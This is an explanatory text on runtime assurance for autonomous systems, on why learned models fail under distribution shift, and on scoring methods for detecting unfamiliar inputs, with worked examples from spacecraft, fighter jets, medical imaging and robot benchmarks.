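The mission's managers decided not to send up the corrected code because it had been tested too little and the deadlock was unlikely to recur in a short run. Overnight, the team designed a six-hour test to cover the remaining 30% of the experiment's objectives. During that test, supporting software unexpectedly failed to confirm that the ion engine had changed state. Remote Agent correctly stopped trying to start the engine, but its record of the spacecraft's state no longer matched the actual state. The mismatch proved harmless, and the experiment met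 all its objectives.

In the ground tests, the planner's testers had also wrongly assumed that a turn would take at most 20 minutes, when real turns could take more than an hour. Later tests showed that the planner would fail to produce a plan in time at about 0.5% of possible starting times. NASA then tried a more powerful version of Livingstone on the Earth Observing-1 satellite, again with simulated faults, according to *Artificial Intelligence May Aid Space Mission Technical Glitches*.

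Deep Space 1's managers had accepted Remote Agent partly because they could do without it. A single command, from the ground or from the spacecraft's conventional fault protection, would disable it completely. The managers could therefore let a complicated program fly the spacecraft without first proving it correct.

### The Simplex architecture

In the 1990s the computer scientist Lui Sha and his colleagues turned that arrangement into a general design called Simplex. For example, a computer might have two programs for sorting a list, a fast one that is too complicated to verify and a slow one that has been proven correct. It runs the fast program and checks that the result is in order and contains all the original items. If the check fails, it discards the result and runs the slow program. A bad command to an aircraft can't be discarded once the aircraft has moved, so the check has to come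 while damage can still be avoided.

Simplex has an advanced controller, which performs well but may contain errors, and a simple trusted one. A runtime monitor checks the system while it runs and determines when to switch to the trusted controller. Engineers prove beforehand that the trusted controller can keep the system safe if it takes over in any state within a set called the recoverable region.

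The recoverable region excludes some states in which nothing has gone wrong yet. A car two metres from a wall and heading towards it at 15 metres per second has not hit anything, but no controller can stop it in time. At each check, the monitor therefore calculates every state the system could reach before the next check, whatever the advanced controller does. If any of those states is outside the recoverable region, the monitor switches to the safe controller immediately. The safety argument does not depend on how the advanced controller works, so that controller can be a neural network. Engineers call this family of designs runtime assurance.

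Take a car heading for a stationary obstacle, with full braking as its trusted controller. The car travels at speed v, the brakes take effect after a delay t, and they then slow the car at a steady rate a. The distance it needs is

d = vt + v²/(2a).

The first term is the distance the car covers during the delay, and the second is its braking distance. At 15 m/s, with a delay of 0.5 seconds and braking of 5 m/s², the car needs 7.5 + 22.5 = 30 metres to stop, so the switch must happen with at least that distance left. If the monitor checks ten times a second, the car moves 1.5 metres between checks, so the monitor should trigger the switch at any reading below 31.5 metres, or slightly farther out if the advanced controller might accelerate.

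Now suppose the road is wet and the car can brake at only 3 m/s². It needs 7.5 + 37.5 = 45 metres to stop. A monitor set for 30 metres switches exactly when its designers intended, and the trusted controller brakes as hard as it can, but the car hits the obstacle at about 9.5 m/s, or 34 km/h, because the 30-metre calculation, though correct, assumed better grip.

The designers could assume weak braking all the time, but then the car would brake 45 metres away even on dry roads where the advanced controller was about to steer safely around the obstacle. At 30 m/s it would brake 165 metres away instead of 105, so the extra distance grows quickly with speed.

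Another option is to check the assumption during use. *RSimplex* (Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha, 2018) adds an uncertainty monitor, which can also trigger the switch, and a trusted controller designed to tolerate some physical failures. In the car, such a monitor might detect that light braking a minute earlier had slowed the car less than expected. It would help only if the driver had braked since reaching the wet road.

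The standards body ASTM International adopted runtime assurance for drones in 2017, in standard F3269, and extended it to other aircraft in 2021. The standard describes how to surround a "complex function", one too complicated to verify by the usual methods, with monitors, a switch and one or more recovery functions. Most of the verification then applies to these simpler parts. The designer still has to choose the limits and show that each recovery function works from those limits, which is where the braking example failed.

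### Automatic recovery in the F-16

A fighter pilot who is disoriented, distracted or unconscious can fly a working aircraft into the ground. *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (Weber, 2024) attributes 26% of aircraft losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths to such crashes. The US Air Force had tried six warning systems on the F-16, but Amy Burns, who managed the programme that replaced them, told Air Force Magazine that the accident rate per flying hour had not changed. Unconscious pilots could not respond to the warnings, and conscious pilots often got them too early and learned to ignore them or turn them off.

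The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which entered service on the F-16 in late 2014, can take control from the pilot. Before take-off, the pilot loads a digital map of the terrain. In flight, the system uses GPS and motion sensors to locate the aircraft on the map, and constantly calculates the path the aircraft would follow in a recovery manoeuvre. In this manoeuvre, the system rolls the wings level and pulls up at five times the force of gravity. When the calculated path is about to touch the highest ground ahead, the system carries out the manoeuvre and then returns control to the pilot.

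This is the Simplex rule in practice. The monitor tests whether the recovery would still work, whereas a simple altitude limit could trigger too late in a steep, fast dive. Pilots' acceptance also depended on the timing. In flight tests, pilots did not want to get closer than about 1.5 seconds from impact. The designers set the system to act when between 0.25 and 0.8 seconds of reaction time remained, by which point an alert pilot would already have pulled up. Pilots can override the system or add to its recovery. The first pilot it saved pulled harder than the computer did.

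Lockheed Martin, which developed the system with the Air Force and NASA, says it has saved 13 pilots and 12 aircraft. The head of the company's Israeli division gave that total at a conference, where she also announced that Israel would install the system on its F-16s, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026). The count may be out of date, because the same total appears in Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, an undated page with text from about 2019.

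Nobody can know how each of those dives would have ended without the system, but very few people could have recovered in the time left. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* states that the system can prevent 98% of these crashes. The evidence for that figure is weaker, because it is a developer's estimate and a count of saves does not include the times the system failed to act. Other services evidently find the record persuasive. The F-35 has had Auto GCAS since 2019, and Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS* (2026) reports that the Navy will add it to its Super Hornets and Growlers.

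The system depends on GPS and the terrain database, so it can't avoid a new radio mast that isn't on the map. It also doesn't account for other traffic, so pulling up could put the aircraft in the path of another one. The laboratory therefore developed a companion system that exchanges data between aircraft and chooses from nine manoeuvres, including pushing the nose down. Because pushing the nose down could fly the aircraft into a hill, the engineers then had to combine the two systems and decide which command should take priority.

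### When the assumptions were wrong

In April 2005 NASA launched DART, the Demonstration of Autonomous Rendezvous Technology, to approach an old communications satellite without human help. (A later asteroid-impact mission had the same initials.) DART's navigation software compared its own estimate of its position with the GPS measurements. If they differed too much, it discarded the estimate and restarted from the measurements. This recovery procedure was reasonable as long as the GPS receiver was accurate.

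NASA's mishap investigators found that the receiver's velocity readings were off by about 0.6 metres per second. Every restart brought the error back into the estimate, which drifted until the software restarted again. The team had known about the fault but had not installed a fix, and had assumed perfect velocity readings in its simulations. DART wasted fuel on the resulting corrections and kept approaching the satellite.

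DART also had a collision-avoidance function, but this relied on the same navigation data. DART struck the satellite, which survived, at about 1.5 metres per second while its computer calculated that it was about 130 metres away and retreating. Nearly four minutes later, the software detected that the fuel had run out and began the procedure for ending the mission. DART could not receive commands from the ground, so controllers could not intervene.

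A more cautious distance limit would have achieved little, since DART's estimate of the distance was wrong. DART needed a separate measurement of how far away the satellite was. Its video sensor was supposed to provide one, but the software would make full use of the sensor only after DART had passed close enough to a particular point in space. The navigation error kept it from getting that close.

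The Mars helicopter Ingenuity navigated by tracking pebbles and other features on the ground. A downward-facing camera took a rapid series of pictures, and the software calculated the helicopter's horizontal speed from how far the features moved between pictures. NASA had designed Ingenuity for up to five flights over flat, textured ground. In January 2024, its 71st flight ended in an emergency landing in an area of smooth sand ripples.

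The 72nd flight, on 18 January, was a short vertical hop. About 20 seconds after take-off, the software could no longer find enough features to track. Investigators from JPL and the company AeroVironment concluded that this most likely caused a bad speed estimate, so the helicopter touched down while moving sideways too fast. It pitched and rolled on the slope of a ripple, and its rotor blades snapped. The investigators had little data from the landing and could not rule out other explanations.

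Landing was Ingenuity's natural fallback, but a safe landing needed the same speed estimate as the rest of the flight. The case is otherwise quite different from that of DART, whose team lost most of its mission to a known fault. Ingenuity's engineers knew that the helicopter needed textured ground, but they were risking an aircraft that had already flown far beyond its original mission.

### Learned controllers within hand-written limits

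Simplex treats the advanced controller as a black box, so researchers have been able to use neural networks in that role with little change to the rest of the design. Much of their work aims to use the safe controller no more than necessary. Some designs return control to the network once the danger has passed, and retrain it using the commands that the monitor rejected. Others recalculate the recoverable region during operation, because a region calculated in advance has to allow for conditions that may not be present.

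In 2026 the US Air Force and the research agency DARPA began flying a standard F-16 under the control of an AI agent. D'Urso (2026), in *DARPA and USAF Fly F-16 with VENOM Autonomy Modification*, explains that the added equipment leaves the jet's core software unchanged and that the pilot can use a switch to change between AI and human control. The pilot is the fallback, and faces all the difficulties of taking over from automation. A pilot may judge better than any monitor whether the AI's tactics make sense, but cannot be relied on to act within a fraction of a second, as Auto GCAS does.

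Language models might allow more flexible recoveries. *A Concept for Autonomous Problem-Solving in Intralogistics Scenarios* (Sigel and Jazdi, 2025) describes a driverless warehouse vehicle that finds a pallet blocking its way. Existing vehicles stop and wait for a worker. The proposed system could use a language model to work out that another vehicle can move pallets, then ask that vehicle for help. It would keep hand-written rules for normal operation and check safety-critical suggestions before carrying them out, because language models can still produce false answers. Sigel and Jazdi had not yet built a prototype to test how well this works.

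Checking a proposed movement is fairly easy if the limits are distances, speeds and forces that the vehicle can measure reliably. It is much harder if the learned component supplies the measurements. A braking monitor needs the distance to any obstacle, and if a neural network has failed to detect a pedestrian, the monitor may calculate correctly from the data it receives and still report that the road is clear. An independent radar could catch some of these mistakes. Another approach is to use statistics to detect when the network's input is unlike its training data, which requires some understanding of why learned systems fail on such inputs.

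## Why learned systems fail when conditions change, 2000 to 2026

A pedestrian detector can get much worse without a single number inside it changing. Suppose it makes mistakes on 2% of daytime images and 20% of night images. If 5% of its images come from the night, its overall error rate is

0.95 × 2% + 0.05 × 20% = 2.9%.

A taxi company then installs it in cars that do half their driving after dark, and the rate becomes

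0.5 × 2% + 0.5 × 20% = 11%.

The 2.9% was accurate, but only for a mixture of day and night that the taxis don't encounter.

### Three kinds of distribution shift

To define distribution shift formally, let x be an input, such as an image, and y the correct answer for it. The training data come from a distribution p(x, y), which gives the probability of each input and answer occurring together. The data in use come from a distribution q(x, y), and there is a shift whenever p and q differ. Either distribution splits into parts in two ways:

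p(x, y) = p(x) p(y|x) = p(y) p(x|y),

where p(y|x) is the probability of answer y given input x. Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012), in *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, sorted shifts by which of these parts changes. Two common causes, according to the tutorial *Dataset Shifts*, are training data that left some cases out and an environment that changed after engineers collected the data.

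Under covariate shift, the mix of inputs changes but p(y|x), the probability of a label given an input, stays the same. A larger share of the taxis' images are dark, but whether a given image shows a pedestrian doesn't depend on which car took it.

Under label shift, some answers become more or less common, but the inputs that go with each answer look the same. In an example from *Machine Learning Q and AI*, engineers train a spam filter on messages that are half spam, but only 10% of real mail is spam. Suppose the filter catches 90% of spam and wrongly flags 10% of legitimate mail. Out of 1,000 messages like those in training, it flags 450 that are spam and 50 that are not. Out of 1,000 real messages, it flags 90 that are spam and 90 that are not. Its error rate is 10% both times, but half the messages it flags are now legitimate. If the engineers know the new proportions, they can correct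 the filter by multiplying its odds of spam by 1/9, so that a message it rated 9 to 1 gets even odds.

Under concept shift, the right answer to the same input changes. A spam filter trained on most people's mail will be wrong for a new user who wants newsletters that others report as spam. Engineers need labels from the new user to fix this.

Real changes often mix the three kinds of shift. Tasche (2023) explains why unlabelled inputs can't settle which one has occurred, since the same set of inputs can be paired with different answers. If the number of messages mentioning invoices doubles, spammers may have begun sending fake bills, or the user may have started a business. Engineers must either assume one kind of shift or collect some labels.

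### Reweighting the old data

Engineers can sometimes correct for covariate shift without any new labels. Hidetoshi Shimodaira worked out the theory in *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function* (2000). The method, importance weighting, gives each old example the weight

w(x) = q(x)/p(x),

which is how common such an input is in use divided by how common it was in training. For the taxis, a night image gets 0.50/0.05 = 10 and a day image gets 0.50/0.95, or about 0.53. The weighted error on the old test images is then 0.95 × 0.53 × 2% + 0.05 × 10 × 20%, or 11%. The engineers could have calculated the taxis' error rate before any taxi left the garage.

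With the same weights in training, a mistake on a night image counts 19 times as much as one on a day image. Shimodaira showed that, given plenty of data, these weights are the best choice when the model is too simple to fit all inputs correctly. A straight line can't match a curve everywhere, and the weights shift the errors to inputs that will be rare. If the model can represent the true relationship, unweighted training does better.

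The method fails if the training data contain no night images, because p(x) is then zero and the ratio is undefined. It works little better with only a few. In a set of 1,000 images with 50 from the night, those 50 carry half the weight, and by a standard formula the whole set is worth only about 190 equally weighted images. When the ratio has no upper limit, weighted estimates can vary widely between samples. A remedy discussed in *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2026) replaces the ratio w with w/(αw + 1 − α), which cannot exceed 1/α. With α at 0.1, no example gets a weight above 10, but the method then corrects only part of the shift. In simulations for *Estimating Unbounded Density Ratios* (2025), an uncorrected model could outperform a corrected one even when the exact ratio was known.

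A further problem is that giving some training examples more weight, to correct for a shift in conditions, can lose its effect as a deep network trains. In *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, Byrd and Lipton (2018) trained a network to tell cats from dogs, varying the relative weight of the two animals from 256:1 to 1:256. Early in training, a heavier weight on dogs made the network answer "dog" more often, but after 1,000 passes through the data the effect had almost vanished. Weighting changes which training images a network gets wrong, so it probably has little effect once the network gets them all right. A penalty that keeps the network's parameters small restored some of the effect, but the size of the correction then depends on the strength of the penalty, which has nothing to do with the shift. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning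 on Dataset Shift* (2025), a small repeat of the experiment, had similar results.

### An upper limit on the damage

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved how bad the error can get for a classifier with two possible answers:

new error ≤ old error + ½D + 4√[(2V ln(2m) + ln(2/δ))/m] + λ.

The old error is the classifier's error rate in its training conditions, for instance 2% by day.

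D measures how different the old and new inputs are for the family of classifiers that the engineers are choosing from. Any two classifiers in the family disagree on some percentage of day images and some percentage of night images, and ½D is the largest difference between those two percentages for any pair. If one pair disagrees on 1% of day images and 31% of night images, ½D is at least 30 percentage points. Engineers can measure these disagreements without labeling the images.

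The square-root term allows for an unlucky sample, since the engineers estimate D from m unlabelled images of each kind. The term shrinks as m grows. V, the VC dimension, measures how flexible the family is, and δ is the accepted risk, perhaps 5%, that the limit is wrong.

The last term, λ, is the lowest total error, old plus new, that any single classifier in the family could achieve. If the best one has an error rate of 1% by day and 2% by night, λ is 3%. Leaving out the sampling allowance, the limit is then 2 + 30 + 3 = 35%, which is above the detector's actual error of 20%. If λ is large, as it can be under concept shift, no classifier in the family does well in both conditions, and success on the old data is a poor guide to the new. Engineers can't measure λ without labels from the new conditions, so a team that relies on the formula is assuming that one classifier can do well in both.

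For modern networks, the formula is more useful as an explanation than as a forecast. An error rate can't exceed 1, but when V and m are both one million, the allowance alone is more than 21.

### Shortcuts

Missing night images explain some failures, but a network can also learn the wrong thing from the images it has. In 2020 Robert Geirhos and colleagues grouped many such cases under the name shortcut learning. A shortcut is a rule that works on the training data and on ordinary tests but isn't the rule the engineers wanted. If most cows in the training photographs stand on grass, the network may rely on the green background to identify cows and miss one on a beach. Training corrects wrong answers, so it doesn't remove a shortcut that produces right ones.

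A year earlier, Geirhos and his colleagues had shown that such a network can recognize objects differently from people. They made pictures that combined the outline of one object with the surface texture of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. When people named one of the two objects, they went by the outline about 96% of the time. A standard network did so 22% of the time. Training on photographs repainted in random artistic styles, which made texture useless as a clue, raised the figure to 81%.

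John Zech and colleagues found a more worrying shortcut in hospitals. In 2018 they trained networks to detect pneumonia, using about 158,000 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and Indiana University. They scored each network by the probability that it would rank a random X-ray with pneumonia above a random one without it, so guessing scores 0.5. A network trained on NIH and Mount Sinai images scored 0.931 on new images from those institutions but 0.815 on images from Indiana.

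About 34% of Mount Sinai's X-rays showed pneumonia, against about 1% at the NIH. A rule based only on which institution an image came from would have scored 0.861. Networks could recognise the institution more than 99.9% of the time, from traces such as the metal markers that technicians place in the corner of an image. Zech's team then built training sets in which pneumonia was equally common at both institutions, and others in which it was ten times as common at one. The tenfold difference raised scores on images from those two institutions but not on images from Indiana. This is good evidence that the networks used the institution to predict pneumonia, though other differences between the hospitals may have contributed to the result. Performance at outside hospitals was significantly worse in three of the study's five comparisons.

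### Many networks with the same test score

In 2020, Alexander D'Amour and colleagues described a problem that is less obvious than a shortcut, which a team can look for if it suspects one. The same training procedure can produce many networks that do equally well on the test data but perform differently in other conditions. The researchers called this underspecification, because the data and the procedure don't determine which of those networks the team will get.

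Researchers trained 50 copies of an image classifier on the same photographs, changing only the random starting numbers. Accuracy on ordinary test images hardly varied between copies, but accuracy on pixelated images varied many times as much. The researchers saw a similar pattern in networks that detect diabetic eye disease when the photographs came from a type of camera missing from the training data. Choosing a copy by its ordinary test score is therefore almost the same as choosing at random if it will be used on pixelated images or with a new type of camera.

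Byrd and Lipton had measured something similar in passing. On a typical test image, 78% of their random restarts agreed on whether it showed a cat or a dog. On pictures of other things, such as ships and frogs, 71% agreed. With only two possible answers, at least half the restarts must agree on any image, so both figures show less agreement than they seem to. In Ben-David's formula, D is large when classifiers that agree under the old conditions disagree under the new ones.

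More data from the same source may not help, because all the copies already fit that source. The team needs tests on which the copies perform differently, and to design them it has to guess what will change.

### Measuring the loss, 2019 to 2021

In 2019 Benjamin Recht and three colleagues tested how much accuracy image classifiers lose on ordinary photographs when hardly anything changes. They made a new test set for ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories that researchers had used as a benchmark for most of a decade. The 10,000 new photographs came from Flickr, as the originals had, and paid workers checked them in the same way. Existing classifiers scored 11 to 14 percentage points lower on the new set than on the original.

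The best classifiers on the old test images were generally also the best on the new ones. That ranking would have changed if years of competition had tuned the classifiers to the old images, as some people had suspected. Recht's team concluded that the new images were slightly harder. Logan Engstrom and colleagues later traced most of that difficulty to the selection process. Recht's team had matched the two sets by the share of workers who agreed that an image fitted its category. With few workers per image, some new images passed partly by luck and were less clear than their scores implied. Correcting for this left only about 3.6 points of an 11.7-point drop in accuracy unexplained. The case shows how hard it can be to measure shift, since even a team that set out to copy a distribution did not quite manage it.

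Shifts in real use can be much larger. In 2021, Pang Wei Koh, Shiori Sagawa and many colleagues published WILDS, a collection of ten datasets with shifts that arise in practice, such as wildlife cameras in new places. One dataset contains images of lymph-node tissue, some with tumours. Networks trained on images from three hospitals correctly classified 93.2% of other images from those hospitals, but 70.3% of images from a hospital they had not trained on. Retraining with different random starts typically changed the second figure by more than six points, as D'Amour's work would suggest. Training methods designed to resist such shifts did not reliably beat ordinary training.

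Also in 2021, John Miller, Rohan Taori and colleagues plotted many models' accuracy on familiar data against their accuracy on shifted data. For several shifts, including the rebuilt ImageNet, satellite images and wildlife photographs, the points fell close to a line. Models did worse on the shifted data, but by a predictable amount, and models that were more accurate on familiar data were also more accurate on shifted data. This "accuracy on the line" was encouraging for anyone trying to improve ordinary accuracy, but less so for designers of robust methods, few of which made a model more accurate on shifted data than the line predicted.

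The pattern has exceptions. The two accuracies showed little correlation on the tissue images in WILDS and under some artificial corruptions. Damien Teney and colleagues later found datasets where they moved in opposite directions, which can happen when a model improves by relying more heavily on a shortcut. A team facing a new kind of shift doesn't know beforehand whether the two accuracies will rise together.

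### Models trained on the web

In 2021 OpenAI's CLIP, trained on 400 million pictures and captions from the web, handled changes in the type of image much better than earlier networks with similar scores on the original test. One version scored 76.2% on the original ImageNet test, the same as an older network trained only on ImageNet. On sketches of the same categories, CLIP scored 60.2% and the older network 25.2%.

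However, the web contains many sketches, so they may not have been out-of-distribution for CLIP, meaning unlike its training data. Prasanna Mayilvahanan and colleagues tested this in two ways. In 2023 they removed the training pictures that most resembled the test images and retrained the model, which still did fairly well. In 2024 they trained on photographs alone, filtering out drawings and other artistic versions, and performance on those versions fell sharply. CLIP could therefore do fairly well without near-copies of the test images in its training data, as long as that data included images in the same general style.

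The same doubt applies to ImageNet-C, a test from 2019 that adds blur, noise, fog and similar faults to photographs. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) found pictures with such faults throughout LAION, a public collection of web images. They therefore devised six distortions that rarely occur online, each with five strengths. One rebuilds a picture from tiles that are other pictures, and another redraws it in bent vertical lines. They tested 58 models and 19 people. The people saw each image for 2.5 seconds and chose among 16 categories.

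The models' scores varied far more on these distortions than on ImageNet-C, but the best models matched or beat the best person on most of them. People still did better on the strongest version of the bent lines. Comparing the best of 58 models with the best of 19 people somewhat favours the models. Even so, people had been far ahead in comparable tests a few years earlier, and these distortions were designed to be new to the models. The models' mistakes overlapped only weakly with people's, so the models had improved without seeing in a more human way.

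Li and colleagues also trained one model on the distorted pictures to show that they still contained enough information to be recognised. Its accuracy rose from 45.2% to 80.6% on the tiled pictures and from 51.2% to 93.6% on the bent lines, with almost no loss on normal photographs. The researchers advise against using the set for training, because it would then no longer test how a model handles unfamiliar pictures.

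### Robots with the camera moved

Robot builders have no equivalent of the web to train their systems on. The current approach is the vision-language-action model, which takes camera images and a written instruction and produces robot arm movements. On LIBERO, a simulated set of tasks such as putting a bowl on a plate, many of these models succeed more than 90% of the time.

*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) changed one aspect of the simulation at a time. The success rate of a model called π0 fell from 94.2% to 15.8% when the camera's view changed, and to 6.6% when the arm started in a different pose. OpenVLA-OFT, a sturdier model with an extra camera on the robot's wrist, fell from 97.1% to 59.7% and 37.2% under the same changes. Some camera changes were only a few degrees, but others doubled the camera's distance, so the drops don't all show fragility under small changes. In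 another test, several models did nearly as well with unrelated objects on the table but much worse when the target object was moved, so they seem to have learned where it usually was.

Rewording the instructions hurt less than most of the other changes because the models made little use of them. When Fei and colleagues deleted the instruction altogether, OpenVLA-OFT did about as well as before on one group of tasks. When they asked for tomato sauce in a scene where training had always called for alphabet soup, models tended to go for the soup, and success fell almost to zero. During training, the models could identify the task from the scene alone, much as an image classifier can learn to identify cows by the grass around them.

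Fei and colleagues retrained a version of OpenVLA-OFT on over 20,000 successful demonstrations with varied scenes, but the added variety helped unevenly. *Beyond World-Frame Action Heads* (2026) presents a method in which the model represents each movement relative to a local frame of reference, inferred from its observations, instead of in coordinates fixed to the room. This makes reaching for a cup look similar from different starting points.

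| What changed | Success before varied training | After varied training | With local frames |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera view | 55.6% | 92.8% | 69.7% |
| Arm's starting pose | 21.7% | 30.3% | 66.0% |
| Wording | 81.0% | 85.8% | 80.1% |
| Lighting | 92.7% | 94.9% | 98.3% |
| Background | 91.0% | 93.9% | 93.3% |
| Image noise | 78.6% | 89.3% | 84.0% |
| Layout | 68.7% | 77.6% | 82.1% |

The last column comes from a different model, so the comparison is loose, but it still suggests that the problem with the starting pose came more from the model's design than from its training data. The same automated process produced both the varied demonstrations and the test scenes, so the 92.8% measures performance on a kind of change the model had trained on.

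Newer policies do better, but a good result on one set of changes doesn't guarantee much about another. One policy that *RoboSeed* (2026) evaluates succeeds 96.75% of the time on LIBERO and 80.03% on the LIBERO-Plus variations, without training on those variations. *LIBERO-MOR* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested seven policies under 22 disturbances at three strengths, including delayed commands and false readings of the arm's position. Their success rates fell from between 79% and 97% under normal conditions to between 40% and 63%. Two policies that both normally scored 95% fell to 57% and 50%. Distracting text in the instruction reduced OpenVLA-OFT's success almost to zero, although five of the seven policies kept most of theirs and OpenVLA-OFT coped fairly well with other changes of wording.

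### Humanity's First Exam

Large language models that also accept images have had the most varied training of all. By late 2026 the best ones were proving famous theorems, and researchers had to search for easy questions that the models got wrong. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) contains 544 such questions, for example how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 families of four. Those within a family require the same skill but differ in details such as names, order or layout.

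Each model answered every question six times. From those answers, Kelly and colleagues calculated the chance that a model would answer all four questions in a family correctly four times each, for 16 correct answers in total. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try, but averaged 86% on the stricter measure. The top model, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 92.4%. The weakest of the 18 models fell from 68.7% to 18.6%.

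Arithmetic explains some of that drop. A model that failed 3% of the time at random would get 16 answers in a row right only about 61% of the time (0.97¹⁶ ≈ 0.61). The best models do much better than that because their failures cluster on particular questions. In one family about spatial relations, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant but rarely failed the other three.

About 73% of the wrong answers were errors of visual perception, often a miscount or a misjudged direction. More reasoning time helped little with these errors. It raised the strict score of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon from 55.1% to 97.5% on mathematical and rule-following questions, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% on vision questions. In another 8% of the wrong answers, the model either accepted a false premise or solved the well-known version of a puzzle when the question had changed a crucial detail. The errors on altered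 puzzles look like shortcut learning in a very capable system.

The exam is weaker evidence about distribution shift than about reliability. Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one of an earlier group of models had got wrong, so the scores don't show how often models fail on everyday questions. Averaged over the 18 models, about half the shortfall came from questions that a model sometimes got right and sometimes wrong. The input was identical each time, so no shift was involved. People working without tools answered 90.8% of the original questions correctly, but nobody tested them on the variants or asked them the same question repeatedly. They did best on the pictures and worst on the logic and arithmetic, the reverse of the models.

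### Does more varied data close the gap or move it?

Results since 2021 suggest that training data matters a good deal to how well models handle changed conditions. Training on web data greatly improved performance on sketches, and the best models in LAION-C handled distortions that their training data almost certainly lacked. On Humanity's First Exam, Anthropic's Claude Fable rose from 49.7% to 73.7% on the strict measure between versions 5.1 and 5.2, although both versions came out after question collection had ended. Models that learned each condition separately and gained nothing elsewhere would not produce results like these.

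The argument that more training data only moves the gap rests on studies that controlled the training set or changed the test. CLIP lost most of its skill with drawings when researchers removed drawings from its training set. Varied demonstrations nearly solved the robot's problem with camera changes but barely improved its handling of new starting poses. A year after LIBERO-Plus, LIBERO-MOR tested a different list of changes and also found large losses. This last result is weaker evidence than it looks, because researchers who build a new test look for whatever still fails, and they would find something even if the total number of failures were falling fast.

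On balance, training on varied data reduces failures, including some on inputs that nobody prepared for. It works best when the new condition resembles something in the data, and less well when the fault is in how the system represents its task. The remaining failures are harder to find. Suppose a detector fails every time in a condition that occurs once in 10,000 images. Its average error from that cause is 0.01%, and a random test of 1,000 images has about a 90% chance of missing the condition. Engineers may have to rely on detecting unfamiliar inputs as they arrive. The average error also depends on how often each condition occurs, as it did for the taxis. During a flood or a power cut, every car in the fleet can face a one-in-10,000 condition at the same time, for most of an evening's driving.

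## Teaching machines to notice the unfamiliar, 2016 to 2026

A self-driving car can respond sensibly to a condition missing from its training data if a runtime monitor flags the input in time for the car to slow down or switch to a trusted controller. Most of these monitors score each input and raise an alarm when the score crosses a threshold. Researchers have mostly competed over how to calculate the score.

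### Three ways to score an input

An image classifier's last layer produces one number per category, called a logit, and the category with the highest logit is the classifier's answer. The softmax function turns the logits f₁, f₂, … fₖ into positive numbers that add up to 1:

pᵢ = exp(fᵢ) / [exp(f₁) + exp(f₂) + … + exp(fₖ)].

Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, proposed flagging any input for which the classifier's highest class probability, known as the maximum softmax probability, is low. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) credits them with coining the term "out-of-distribution detection".

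A network's top probability isn't reliable by itself. When Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random noise to a network trained on handwritten digits, its top probability averaged 91%. But real digits usually scored even higher, so a threshold could separate most of them from most of the noise.

Softmax also discards information, because it depends only on the differences between logits. Suppose a familiar image gets logits of 8, 4 and 2 for pedestrian, cyclist and car, and a strange one gets 4, 0 and −2. The top probability is 98% for both, although all the evidence for the second image is weaker. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, proposed the energy score, which keeps that information:

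E = −log[exp(f₁) + exp(f₂) + … + exp(fₖ)].

The familiar image has an energy of about −8 and the strange one about −4, and the higher energy indicates that the image is unfamiliar. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) reverses this relationship. Liu and colleagues found a similar pair of real images. A network trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles, gave a top probability of 1.0 to a photograph from that collection and 0.99 to a picture of a house number. Their energies were −11.19 and −7.11.

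A different approach is to look at the network's features, the numbers in the layer before the logits. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, averaged the features of all the training images in each category c to get a centre, μ_c. They also calculated a covariance matrix, Σ, which records how much each feature varies within categories and how the features vary together. The squared Mahalanobis distance from an image with features z to a category's centre is

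(z − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ_c),

and the detector flags the image if even the nearest centre is too far away. Σ⁻¹ adjusts for normal variation. If two features vary independently, with standard deviations of 1 and 10, being 5 units off counts as 25 on the first but only 0.25 on the second.

### Grading a detector

The usual overall measure of a detector is AUROC, which Zech's team used for pneumonia. Here it is the probability that a randomly chosen familiar input gets a more familiar-looking score than a randomly chosen unfamiliar one. AUROC doesn't require choosing a threshold, but a working system needs one, so researchers also set the threshold to accept 95% of familiar inputs and report how many unfamiliar ones it wrongly accepts.

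The table uses this second grade for networks trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on house numbers.

| Experiment | Score | House numbers missed |
|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | Maximum softmax probability | 67.5% |
| Lee and colleagues | Mahalanobis distance, last layer only | 45.5% |
| Lee and colleagues | Mahalanobis distance, several layers and adjusted images | 3.6% |
| Liu and colleagues | Maximum softmax probability | 48.5% |
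| Liu and colleagues | Energy | 35.6% |

The softmax score did much better in one experiment than in the other, although both used the same two collections of pictures. The networks were different, and here that mattered more than switching from softmax to energy. The grades can also rank the two scores differently. Energy accepted fewer house numbers as familiar than softmax did, but its AUROC was slightly lower, at 91.0% against 91.9%.

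### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose a detector catches 95% of unfamiliar inputs and wrongly flags 5% of ordinary ones, and that one input in 1,000 is unfamiliar. Out of 100,000 inputs, 100 are unfamiliar, and the detector flags 95 of them. It also flags 5% of the other 99,900, which is 4,995 false alarms. Only 95 of its 5,090 alarms, about 2%, are correct.

AUROC doesn't reflect this problem because it doesn't depend on how common unfamiliar inputs are. For half the alarms to be right, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from one ordinary input in 20 to about one in 1,050. At one in 20, a car that checks ten images a second would have a false alarm every two seconds on average. Requiring several flagged images in a row helps, but less than it might seem to, since whatever causes a false alarm in one image is usually still there in the next.

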